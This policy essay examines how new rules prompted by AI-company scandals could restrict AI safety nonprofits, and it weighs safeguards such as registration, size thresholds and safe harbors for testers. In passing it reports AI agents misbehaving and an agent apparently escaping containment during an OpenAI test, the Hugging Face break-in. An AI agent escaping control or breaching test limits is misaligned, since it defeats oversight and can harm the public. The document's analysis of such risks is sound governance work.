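On September 23, two House Republican committee chairmen, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, asked the IRS to investigate nonprofits that they accuse of spreading Chinese disinformation against American data centers (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race*). Smith has also called on the Treasury to strip nonprofits of their tax exemptions if they take Chinese money to stir up opposition to data centers, according to NOTUS. The chairmen based their case against these critics of AI infrastructure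 partly on an AI company's research. Their letter cited a report by OpenAI, according to *Investigations of US Nonprofits*, a tracker kept by ICNL, a group that studies nonprofit law.

The tracker has about 50 entries on congressional inquiries between late March and mid-October 2026. Four concern opposition to AI infrastructure, and none names an AI safety nonprofit. The danger to these groups is that someone will define the suspect category loosely. A nonprofit that wants AI companies to slow down may never mention data centers, but an official looking for groups that obstruct American AI could easily put it on the same list as groups that oppose them. The IRS's old lookout list had a similar fault, since a phrase in an application was enough to delay it.

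### Donations and bank accounts

AI safety nonprofits have few large donors, so an investigation of one funder could affect many of them. The House Democrats' letter lists grantmaking foundations among the reported targets of the Treasury's plan. The Senate letter names no major funder of AI safety, but nervous foundations may avoid controversial grants before anyone investigates them, as some did after 1969.

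Employees of AI companies are becoming another important source of money. In *The Flood*, the policy writer Anton Leicht expects many of them to grow very rich as their companies go public and to spend some of that money on AI politics. He warns that only a handful of advocacy groups are ready to receive it, and that a tight cluster of groups is easy to attack. He says rival political funds spent enormous sums for and against Alex Bores, a supporter of AI safety laws who lost a 2026 Democratic primary in New York. Leicht thinks such fights have already persuaded some candidates to avoid discussing AI.

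This money also ties the groups' income to the companies they monitor. A scandal that cut the value of an AI company's shares would shrink its employees' gifts just when advocates needed money to oppose a bad rule. FTX's collapse had a similar effect in 2022. METR is less exposed than many advocacy groups because it refuses such gifts.

No bank appears to have publicly closed an AI safety nonprofit's account because of an AI company's misconduct. A testing group in California also looks much less risky to a bank than a charity that sends cash to a war zone. An official accusation of foreign influence could change that, because the bank would then have to pay to investigate a small customer.

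### Disclosure and lobbying rules

In July 2026 Representative Lance Gooden asked the Justice Department to check whether groups involved in AI advocacy were hiding foreign money (Rep. Gooden's office, 2026). His letter refers to laws on foreign lobbying and nonprofits' political activity, including the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign interests to register. The letter's wording covers any advocacy related to AI, so it applies more directly to AI safety groups than the complaints about data centers do.

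That month the House Ways and Means Committee also took up two bills on foreign money, the Foreign Funding Transparency Act and the Stopping Foreign Influence in Elections Act. Martinez (2026) objects in *Expanding IRS Data Collection Powers Would Harm Donor Privacy, Taxpayers* that the bills would give the IRS too much information about donors. He works for a taxpayers' group that often litigates against tax agencies. Disclosure is usually less burdensome than a ban, and voters have a fair interest in knowing whether a foreign government is paying for a campaign. But a broad definition of foreign funding could cover harmless income, such as METR's contract with the EU's AI Office.

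A company involved in a lawsuit can also demand disclosure. In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to Encode, an advocacy group that helped write California's SB 53, and to six other nonprofits that had criticized the company. NBC News reported this, according to *Silicon Valley scares AI security advocates*. OpenAI wanted the groups' communications about Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. It also wanted Encode's communications about SB 53.

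Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, said the company wanted to know who was funding these groups and whether they were coordinating. These were fair questions to ask Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's case. But OpenAI also demanded messages about a state safety bill, and their relevance to a lawsuit about its structure is less clear. A group with a few employees can lose weeks answering such a demand even if it has nothing to hide, and other critics may decide it is safer to keep quiet.

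### Pressure with other causes

Most of this pressure would exist even if no AI company had misbehaved.

| Pressure | Main cause | Effect on AI safety nonprofits so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's subpoenas, 2025 | A lawsuit, and criticism of OpenAI's restructuring | Direct, on Encode and possibly others |
| OpenAI's dismissals, October 2026 | Disputed | METR lost its technical contact |
| Limits on embedded assessors, November 2026 | Trade secrets and security | Direct, on METR and Transluce |
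| Reported Treasury plans, August 2026 | Politics | None named |
| Request about data-center opponents, September 2026 | Competition with China | None named |
| Bills on foreign funding, July 2026 | Fear of foreign influence | None yet |
| Backlash against AI money in elections | Political spending | Some candidates avoid AI policy |

Only the embedded assessments have a clear link to misconduct, and in that case the Hugging Face break-in led to more access. AI safety nonprofits could therefore face heavy new restrictions, none of them caused by a lab scandal. A scandal could still make matters worse by giving politicians a popular reason to adopt a measure they already wanted, much as Congress used the anger over tax avoidance in 1969.

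### Whether blame would reach these groups

As in the Skandia case, blame could spread through a shared form, shared visible traits or a trait that people had overlooked. An AI company and a small charity have different forms, so blame is unlikely to spread between them that way. OpenAI is a partial exception because a nonprofit controls it, and people who wanted to stop its restructuring proposed rules for other nonprofits.

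Visible traits link safety nonprofits to AI labs more strongly. People move between the labs and the groups that evaluate them. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that Tom Cunningham left OpenAI over its reluctance to publish unwelcome economic research and now works at METR. Lab employees also fund advocacy groups, and labs and nonprofits use the same terms, such as *safety case*, a structured argument that a company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. Transluce will review OpenAI's safety case documents, while Altman has used the term to argue for pacing AI development rather than stopping it. A legislator who hears the same terms from both may not notice which kind of organization a speaker works for.

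The overlooked trait is probably the evaluators' dependence on the companies whose models they test. Few people outside the field have asked who chooses the evaluators, what they may publish or who pays for their computing. Many more people would ask if a model caused serious harm after an outside group had tested it. METR and Transluce can reply that they took no payment for the work, but METR accepted free access and computing credit, and OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs. Critics would find more to object to in Goodfire, a company that OpenAI reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion. That conflict of interest could damage the other evaluators' reputations even though they do not share it.

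Public criticism of the labs, by contrast, distances a nonprofit from them. Nobody is likely to mistake a group that OpenAI has subpoenaed for OpenAI's ally. Advocacy groups can establish this distance easily, but they expose themselves to retaliation. Evaluators find it harder because they need the companies' goodwill, though they sometimes manage it. NPR reports that METR's November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research worried many people in the field and led to calls for regulation.

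### How a scandal can help

Misconduct by AI companies can also make AI safety nonprofits more useful. About two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, advocacy groups asked Congress to investigate it and to consider independent oversight of the most advanced AI systems (Public Citizen, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*, 2026). OpenAI brought in METR to audit the incident, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work within the companies.

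This resembles what happened to the restaurants near Chipotle. If people still want AI but no longer trust a company to check its own models, an organization that can check them becomes more valuable. But the new work may not go to nonprofits. Australia plans to require independent evaluation but have a government institute do it, and two of OpenAI's four assessors are not nonprofits.

Demand for audits can also lead to regulation of auditors. After the fraud at Enron, Congress required more auditing of listed companies and put the auditing firms under a new oversight board. The bankruptcy law reserved a market for credit counselors who met its conditions. AI evaluators could likewise end up with more work and a licensing requirement. A large group might welcome that, but a group with five employees might have to close.

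### A rough estimate

A rule that follows misconduct by an AI company hampers these nonprofits only if four things happen. There must be a trigger, someone must respond with a category-wide rule, the rule must cover the nonprofits, and it must lack an exemption that works in practice. The chance of all four is

P = P(trigger) × P(rule, given a trigger) × P(coverage, given a rule) × P(no working exemption, given coverage)

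The three illustrations below concern federal or state rules in the United States up to the end of 2029.

| Illustration | Trigger | Rule | Coverage | No working exemption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: lawmakers do little and write narrowly | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| Middle: lawmakers respond, with some careless drafting | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 5.4% |
| High: a severe incident and hurried drafting | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.8% |

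The estimated probability of a triggering incident has the best evidence. AI companies' agents misbehaved so often in 2026 that another serious incident within three years is very likely. There is some evidence on how often scandals lead to rules, but none comes from a long record of AI scandals.

The coverage figure is mostly judgment. None of the seven AI rules and proposals compared earlier would plainly cover an ordinary evaluator, though three might cover one in particular circumstances, such as after it released or modified a model. This supports 0.1 or 0.3 better than 0.5. However, careless drafting does happen, as when the House bill of 1969 covered research institutes that nobody had accused of anything.

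The figure for exemptions is almost entirely judgment, because past outcomes vary enough to support nearly any number. The research institutes got partial relief in 1969, about half of the paused virus projects got exemptions after 2014, and the NIH accepted no requests for exceptions in 2025.

The high estimate is about four times the middle one, and almost none of the difference comes from the chance of misconduct by an AI company. It comes from the chances that a rule follows, that the rule covers safety nonprofits and that they get no exemption, each of which is a half to two-thirds higher. Learning how lawmakers draft definitions could therefore change the estimate a lot, while better data on how often AI companies misbehave would barely affect it.

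A further problem is that the steps are connected. A disaster makes a rule more likely and also makes it more likely to be broad. Suppose 90 percent of triggers are ordinary scandals, with chances of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 for the last three steps, and 10 percent are disasters, with chances of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. The chance of harm after a trigger is then

0.9 × (0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3) + 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8) = 7.2%

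Averaging each step over all triggers and then multiplying the averages (0.45 × 0.25 × 0.35) gives only 3.9 percent. In this example, disasters are a tenth of the triggers but account for about 70 percent of the risk.

### How often scandals end in rules

*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) examines how American state legislatures respond to mass shootings, using 25 years of data on more than 20,000 gun bills and more than 3,000 gun laws. A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in that state over the next year by about 15 percent, but had no significant effect on the number of laws that tightened gun restrictions. In states with Republican legislatures, mass shootings were followed by more laws that loosened restrictions.

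A state that usually considers 20 gun bills a year would consider 23 after a mass shooting. Only about one in six bills in the study's data became law, so the three extra bills would produce about half a law even if they passed at the same rate as the others. Gun policy divides the American parties more deeply than AI policy has so far, so laws on AI may be easier to pass. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that a burst of new bills means a law is coming, or that any law that passes will be stricter.

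The early American response to the AI break-ins followed this pattern. In August 2026 The Next Web counted a request for a committee briefing, a bill to shut down AI development that was "going nowhere in this Congress", a demand from state officials to preserve evidence, and five letters from members of Congress. There had been no hearing, subpoena or rule. But this was only a few weeks after the news, and the 1969 reforms took four years from the Treasury's report to the president's signature.

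Theranos is a good example of a scandal that led to no lasting category-wide rule. The company claimed that it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood, and newspaper reports in 2015 revealed that its technology did not work as promised. It offered *laboratory-developed tests*, which a laboratory designs and uses itself. The FDA had long chosen not to regulate most of these tests as medical devices, but in 2014 it proposed to start doing so. As in 1969, a proposal already existed when the scandal broke.

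Despite the scandal, the FDA shelved the proposal in late 2016, and Congress left a bill on the subject out of its year-end spending law in 2022. The FDA finally adopted a rule in May 2024, but associations of laboratories sued, and a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025. This returned honest laboratories to the old arrangement nearly ten years after the scandal. The laboratories had strong allies in hospitals and universities, and officials could punish Theranos under existing law. AI safety nonprofits have fewer allies, and the laws on runaway AI agents are much less complete, so their prospects may be worse than the Theranos case suggests.

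Other cases also suggest that scandals often don't lead to restrictive rules. FTX's collapse led to no new federal law that restricted crypto companies, and He Jiankui's creation of gene-edited babies did not lead to a global moratorium. Hail and colleagues found a link between scandals and later regulation in only about half of the countries they studied. These comparisons don't give a rate for AI, but together they are more consistent with a 0.2 to 0.5 chance of a rule after a trigger than with a 0.8 chance.

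People write histories of scandals that changed the law and soon forget those that did not, so they tend to overestimate how often scandals lead to rules. Suppose 10 of 50 scandals end in category-wide rules, a rate of 20 percent. If people later remember nine of those 10 but only six of the other 40, then 60 percent of the scandals they remember ended in rules. Anyone who reasons from famous cases, such as the Ford Foundation's grants, is likely to make this mistake. Counting only published rules causes a smaller error in the opposite direction, because some restrictions are never announced. Open-source groups, for example, did not know about the IRS's lookout list for years.

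No forecaster appears to have published a probability that a rule following lab misconduct will hamper AI safety nonprofits. Leicht predicts a backlash against political spending by lab employees but gives no probability. Given the base rates and the narrow coverage of current AI laws, 1 to 10 percent by the end of 2029 seems reasonable. Reaching the high end would probably take a disaster or a model escaping at an evaluator. A nonprofit is much more likely to lose access to a model it needs, because a single company can make that decision.

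## How collateral damage can be prevented

AI safety nonprofits can do little to stop an AI company from misbehaving, but they can influence the rules that follow. A definition or an exemption usually determines whether a rule restricts a harmless group, and lawmakers could often write both more carefully.

### Rules about activities

A rule that bans a dangerous act does not restrict organizations that don't commit it. China's ban on implanting edited embryos, for example, allows most laboratory research on embryos to continue. A rule based on an organization's legal form restricts harmless organizations that have that form and misses offenders that have a different one.

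The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on federal oversight of the most powerful AI models, would require developers to publish a report when they deploy a new model. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties. Giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation would not count as deploying it, so a developer could give the evaluator METR an unreleased model without first publishing a report.

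The bill also makes any loss of control of such a model a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report within 72 hours. California's SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so the federal wording fits the Hugging Face break-in much better. However, the bill does not define "loss of control", and a developer might argue that an agent it could still switch off was never out of control.

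Restricting a dangerous activity rather than a type of institution fails when drafters cannot describe the danger precisely. The NIH's 2025 suspensions applied to research with certain outcomes, but those outcomes were defined so broadly that the agency stopped ordinary tuberculosis research.

### Size thresholds

A threshold exempts organizations too small to cause the harm. The heavier duties in the FRONTIER Act apply to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier. A nonprofit that raised $100 million and spent all of it on AI research would fall far short of both spending thresholds, so it would be exempt from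 these duties even if donations counted as revenue.

These figures include a developer's affiliates, so a company could not escape the rule by splitting itself up. But the bill defines affiliates as organizations linked by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that definition may leave out a nonprofit that a lab controls directly. The omission is probably a drafting mistake, and adding "directly or" would fix it.

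The bill's thresholds have the same weakness as California's: they depend on who trained a model, not on who runs it. An official would review them at least every two years but could only raise them, which would protect small groups as computing gets cheaper. If smaller models became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to lower them.

### Exemptions for registered work

Lawmakers can also exempt an activity, regardless of who does it, on the condition that an authority is notified. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, which could stop AI companies from jointly delaying a dangerous model. A proposed amendment that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published in June would let organizations share information about AI security risks in good faith. It would also let them coordinate a delay if they first gave the attorney general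 written notice.

Companies, charities and universities could all use this exemption. Officials would learn from the notice who was relying on the exemption, which would make abuse easier to detect. Congress used a similar method in 1969, when it defined operating foundations by how they spent their money, and the EU also considers the work when it vets researchers under Article 40. The main weakness is delay, as the slow start in Europe shows. A deadline after which silence counts as approval would help.

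### Safe harbors for testers

Researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have some protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal computer crime law, as CyberScoop reports. Many companies have made similar promises. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, research on AI safety lacks comparable protection.

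The Justice Department's promise does not stop a company from closing a tester's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) therefore proposed that AI companies promise not to take legal action against people doing good-faith safety research or suspend their accounts. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbor, and the Federation of American Scientists has proposed that Congress protect independent researchers by law.

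In 2026, protection for AI testers in the United States was still mostly voluntary. HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for reporting software flaws, published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor for companies to adopt. A company has less reason to adopt it if testing could expose problems it wants to hide.

Some proposals described as safe harbors would protect AI companies instead of the people who test their products. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let developers apply to have regulations waived or modified (Mitchell, 2025, *Senate Commerce Chair Cruz releases AI 'sandbox' bill*). California's SB 813 would have set up voluntary outside testing and given participating companies some legal protection. It stalled in 2025, and the AI safety nonprofit Fathom planned to bring back a refined version in 2026 (Axios, 2025, *Bill spotlight*). Such a law could create work for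 evaluators, but it would do little to protect a university group that tests a model without the company's consent.

Britain has legislated for tests of whether an AI model will produce images of child sexual abuse. Making such an image is a crime there, so a developer that tested its own model could commit the crime it was trying to prevent. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked" from such tests or faced significant legal risk. They therefore could not tell when their safeguards had failed.

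Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create a legal defense for people they authorize to test whether technology can produce child sexual abuse material. The defense can also cover tests for extreme pornography and for sexual images made without a person's consent. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorization, make it a crime to break them, charge fees and withdraw the authorization. They can authorize AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

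The Act that lets ministers create this defense for testers also makes it a crime to possess an AI tool made to generate child abuse images. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* confirms that the defense can cover that crime without a later amendment. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners already wanted the plan to go further when the government announced it in November 2025. Ministers have had the power to create the defense since June 29, 2026, but they do not appear to have issued the regulations needed to bring it into effect. The law also does not protect people who test AI agents for other dangers.

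### Expiry dates and reviews

A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Such clauses suit rules that lawmakers write soon after a scandal, when they know least about it. American foundations had to persuade Congress to relax the 1969 law, and the most important change took 15 years. If the law had included a five-year sunset clause, supporters of each restriction would have had to persuade Congress to renew it.

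Lawmakers can give a rule an expiry date, but renewing it can become routine. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, set several surveillance powers to expire in 2005. Congress extended them repeatedly, and some lapsed only in 2020. An expiry date can also end a good rule, and a small nonprofit may struggle to pay for a new lobbying campaign every few years.

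A required review, like the one in the White House's 2026 policy on dangerous biological research, is weaker than an expiration date because the rule stays in force if nobody acts on the findings. Reviews work better for technical details, such as computing thresholds, that an official can change without a new law.

### Penalties for the offender first

Punishing the offender under existing law gives the public a response without restricting anyone else. After Jesse Gelsinger's death, the FDA stopped trials at the institute responsible and required only monitoring plans from others. Studies of share prices conflict on whether penalties stop blame from spreading.

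Penalties require a law that the offender has broken. The FRONTIER Act would be such a law for AI companies, with fines of up to $1 million per violation and each day counted as a separate violation. A developer that reported an incident 30 days late could owe $30 million. But fining one company does not make other companies' agents safer, so fines cannot replace a general rule when the hazard is common to the whole field.

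### One ban, rewritten twice

Suppose that, after another escape, a legislator proposes this ban:

> No person may test an autonomous AI agent that has live access to the internet.

The ban would stop careless tests, but it would also stop evaluators from learning how an agent behaves on the real internet before customers use it. An obvious way to protect AI safety nonprofits is to add a sentence:

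> This section does not apply to nonprofit organizations.

A longer version exempts the work instead:

> No person may test an autonomous AI agent with live internet access unless the test is registered. The tester must tell the regulator what it will test, who controls the tester and who is paying. It must limit the agent to listed websites and actions, be able to stop it at once, and report any breach of these limits within 72 hours. Registration takes effect after ten working days unless the regulator objects. Organizations under common control, direct or indirect, count as one tester. A serious breach suspends all of that tester's registrations.

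The table applies each version to four invented organizations: a lab, a nonprofit affiliate whose board the lab appoints and which borrows the lab's engineers, an independent evaluator that takes no money from labs, and a university group of four researchers.

| | Original ban | Nonprofit exemption | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | Banned | Banned, but can move its tests to the affiliate | Allowed with containment and reporting |
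| Lab's nonprofit affiliate | Banned | Allowed without conditions | Allowed on the same terms, and suspended if the lab is |
| Independent evaluator | Banned | Allowed without conditions if it is a nonprofit | Allowed with containment and reporting |
| University group | Banned | Allowed without conditions if the university counts as a nonprofit | Allowed with containment and reporting |

The nonprofit exemption lets the lab continue its tests under another name. Suppose the lab runs 1,000 live tests a year, the evaluator 20 and the university group 10. Suppose also that one in 1,000 uncontained tests leads to an escape, and that containment prevents nine in ten escapes.

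expected escapes = number of tests × chance of an escape per test

With no rule, the 1,030 tests would produce an average of 1.03 escapes a year. The nonprofit exemption would not lower that number if the lab moved all its tests to the affiliate. Registration would lower it to about 0.1 without stopping any tests.

The nonprofit exemption also leaves out some organizations it should protect. Apollo Research, for example, is no longer a nonprofit, so the ban would still apply to it. A state university may legally be part of the government rather than a nonprofit, so the exemption might not cover it either.

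The registration version also has gaps. An agent may escape from a supposedly offline test, as apparently happened at OpenAI, so the containment and reporting duties should apply to such tests too. A lab might also avoid the rule by calling a risky trial ordinary internal work. To prevent this, the rule could cover any live use of an agent that has not passed a registered test.

Small groups would need some relief from the paperwork, such as a single registration that covers a series of similar tests. If each test had to be registered separately and each registration took ten hours, a team of four university researchers running ten tests a year would spend 100 hours on registration. The regulator should not require the developer's permission for a test, because a company could then use the rule to keep out its critics.

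### What nonprofits can prepare

A nonprofit is easier to tell apart from the labs when it is financially independent of them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* recommends funding work on safety standards only with money from outside the industry, while having AI companies pay for shared testing tools. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. A developer could not hire a compliance auditor if either had a financial interest in the other.

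Evaluators need to know what counts as a financial interest. Free computing credit from a developer might count, and so might shares that a new employee kept from a previous job at a lab. A group that already publishes its rules on gifts, shares and job moves will have less to explain after a scandal, and it can offer lawmakers a definition that works in practice.

Coalitions let small groups share the cost of lawyers and lobbying. Four research institutes won changes to the 1969 tax bill with a joint statement, and a coalition of nonprofits helped rewrite FATF's Recommendation 8. But AI safety groups do not all want the same rules. An advocacy group may campaign for a strict licensing law that a five-person evaluation group could not afford to comply with.

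It also helps to have model legislative text ready before a scandal, like the test that the research institutes offered senators in 1969. The FRONTIER Act went from a public discussion draft to a formal bill in seven weeks, so a group that starts drafting after the news breaks may be too late. AI safety nonprofits could agree now on how to define an evaluation and an affiliate, and on conditions for a registered test. They should write the restriction and the exemption as one clause, since lawmakers might otherwise adopt the restriction and drop the exemption.

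### Self-regulation in nuclear power

American nuclear utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. According to the congressional auditor GAO, a presidential commission had recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence" beyond what the government required.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects and grades plants, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay opening them until they had fixed safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. It has also twice shown its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

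In the early 1980s, a typical nuclear plant produced 63 percent of its maximum output and shut down automatically six or seven times a year. About three decades later, a typical plant produced 91 percent and had no automatic shutdowns, according to a presentation published by the think tank CSIS. The presentation credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but it only compares the two periods. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so INPO's contribution can't be determined from these figures.

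INPO keeps its reports confidential, which may make plant managers more candid but leaves the public uninformed. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* describes a watchdog group's finding that INPO had recorded problems the NRC apparently neither investigated nor made public. Membership is also voluntary, and *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several new nuclear companies are reluctant to join.

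### Self-regulation in the chemical industry

The main American chemical trade association started its Responsible Care program in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to accept more than 100 management practices, but they assessed their own progress, set their own targets for reducing pollution and faced no outside inspection. A decade later, the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

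King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members reduced their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies between 1990 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how poisonous they are and used each plant's size and line of business to predict its emissions:

relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

Members were dirtier than similar companies when the program began, and then improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during the study. The results give no sign that membership helped, though they do not prove that it slowed improvement. King and Lenox suggest that membership can work as a "smoke screen" that makes poor performers look like everyone else.

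The program may have done more for safety. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, studied 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. Members had 1.59 serious accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 for non-members, but more hazardous companies may have been more likely to join. After adjusting for this, the paper estimates that the program reduced members' accident rate by 69 percent, from 4.31 to 1.32. The result is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level, and it depends on an assumption about why companies joined.

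Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast by noting that preventing accidents saves a company money on insurance and lawsuits, while reducing pollution often requires expensive equipment. If they are right, voluntary standards work best when they require something members would benefit from anyway. An AI evaluator already has good reason to protect confidential models, because it would lose access after a leak, but it has less reason to publish findings that would anger a developer.

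Responsible Care seems to have reduced spillover. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King examined how accidents affected the share prices of other chemical companies. An average accident cost others in the industry about 0.3 percent of their value before Bhopal, 1.1 percent afterwards, and almost nothing once the program had started. Barnett and King found no evidence that fading memories of Bhopal explained the later decline.

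Under the program, accidents at member companies did less harm to everyone else, but members were no better protected than non-members. A company could therefore benefit without joining, and a code of conduct for AI safety nonprofits might have the same problem.

The pollution program required independent certification from 2005, but *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* found no clear average effect on emissions at 821 plants. INPO's inspections, by contrast, affected insurance and could lead to a shutdown, which may be why INPO's record looks better. Funders of AI safety could impose a similar penalty by refusing grants to evaluators that fail an inspection.

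The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own association, is closer to Responsible Care. Lawfare points out that the Forum has no legal authority, mandatory membership or government oversight, and recommends copying the body through which American brokers police one another under federal supervision. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* is more hopeful about voluntary programs because of their record in aviation and nuclear power, but a strong government regulator also supervises companies in both industries.

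### Objections to special treatment

Exemptions can become loopholes, as charity status did for credit counseling agencies before Congress regulated their conduct through section 501(q). Conditions on conduct reduce this risk but do not remove it. In the worked example, a lab could avoid the common-control clause by paying a formally independent contractor to run its tests, although the regulator would still know who was paying.

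Nonprofits can also cause harm, since an escaped agent is equally dangerous whoever was running it. This is a good argument against exempting groups just because they are nonprofits, and it is why the registration version gives every tester the same duties. AI safety groups will be more persuasive if they ask for rules they can follow than if they ask for an exemption.

Evaluators that keep their distance from labs may lose access to them. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce "survive on whatever access they can negotiate". The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers a legal right to access the largest developers' records, staff and systems, so they would depend less on the developers' goodwill.

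The developer would still choose its verifier and might prefer a lenient one. The bill discourages leniency by revoking a verifier's license if a model it approved proves unsafe, unless the verifier had warned the developer and recommended an adequate fix. Small evaluators could work as subcontractors but would have to meet the same obligations as the licensed verifier. An evaluator without a license would still have to negotiate.

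### Which tools have the best evidence

No study has directly tested whether any of these tools reduces collateral damage from a category-wide rule, so the ranking relies on case histories, the wording of laws and studies of related questions. Tools rank higher when the evidence suggests they protect harmless organizations without leaving the danger in place.

| Rank | Tool | Best evidence | Main weakness |
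|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defining the dangerous activity | Embryo research continued in China; several virus studies resumed within two months in 2014 | New dangers are hard to describe |
| 2 | Exemptions by function | Research institutes won partial relief in 1969 | Officials can delay or refuse |
| 3 | Size thresholds | Current American AI laws leave ordinary evaluators out | Small groups can be dangerous too |
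| 4 | Coalitions with specific text | Changes to the 1969 tax bill and to Recommendation 8 | Other causes may explain the success |
| 5 | Self-regulation | Less spillover among chemical companies; better results at nuclear plants | Without penalties, it can hide poor conduct |
| 6 | Safe harbors for testers | Existing practice in software security | Little experience with AI |
| 7 | Penalties for the offender first | Studies of share prices, which conflict | Does not fix a shared hazard |
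| 8 | Expiry dates and reviews | Few comparable cases | Renewal can become routine |
| 9 | Financial and staff independence | Indirect evidence that visible differences limit blame | Can cost access |

Independence ranks last only because nobody has tested it. Publishing a policy on gifts and shareholdings costs very little, so a nonprofit has no reason to wait for better evidence.
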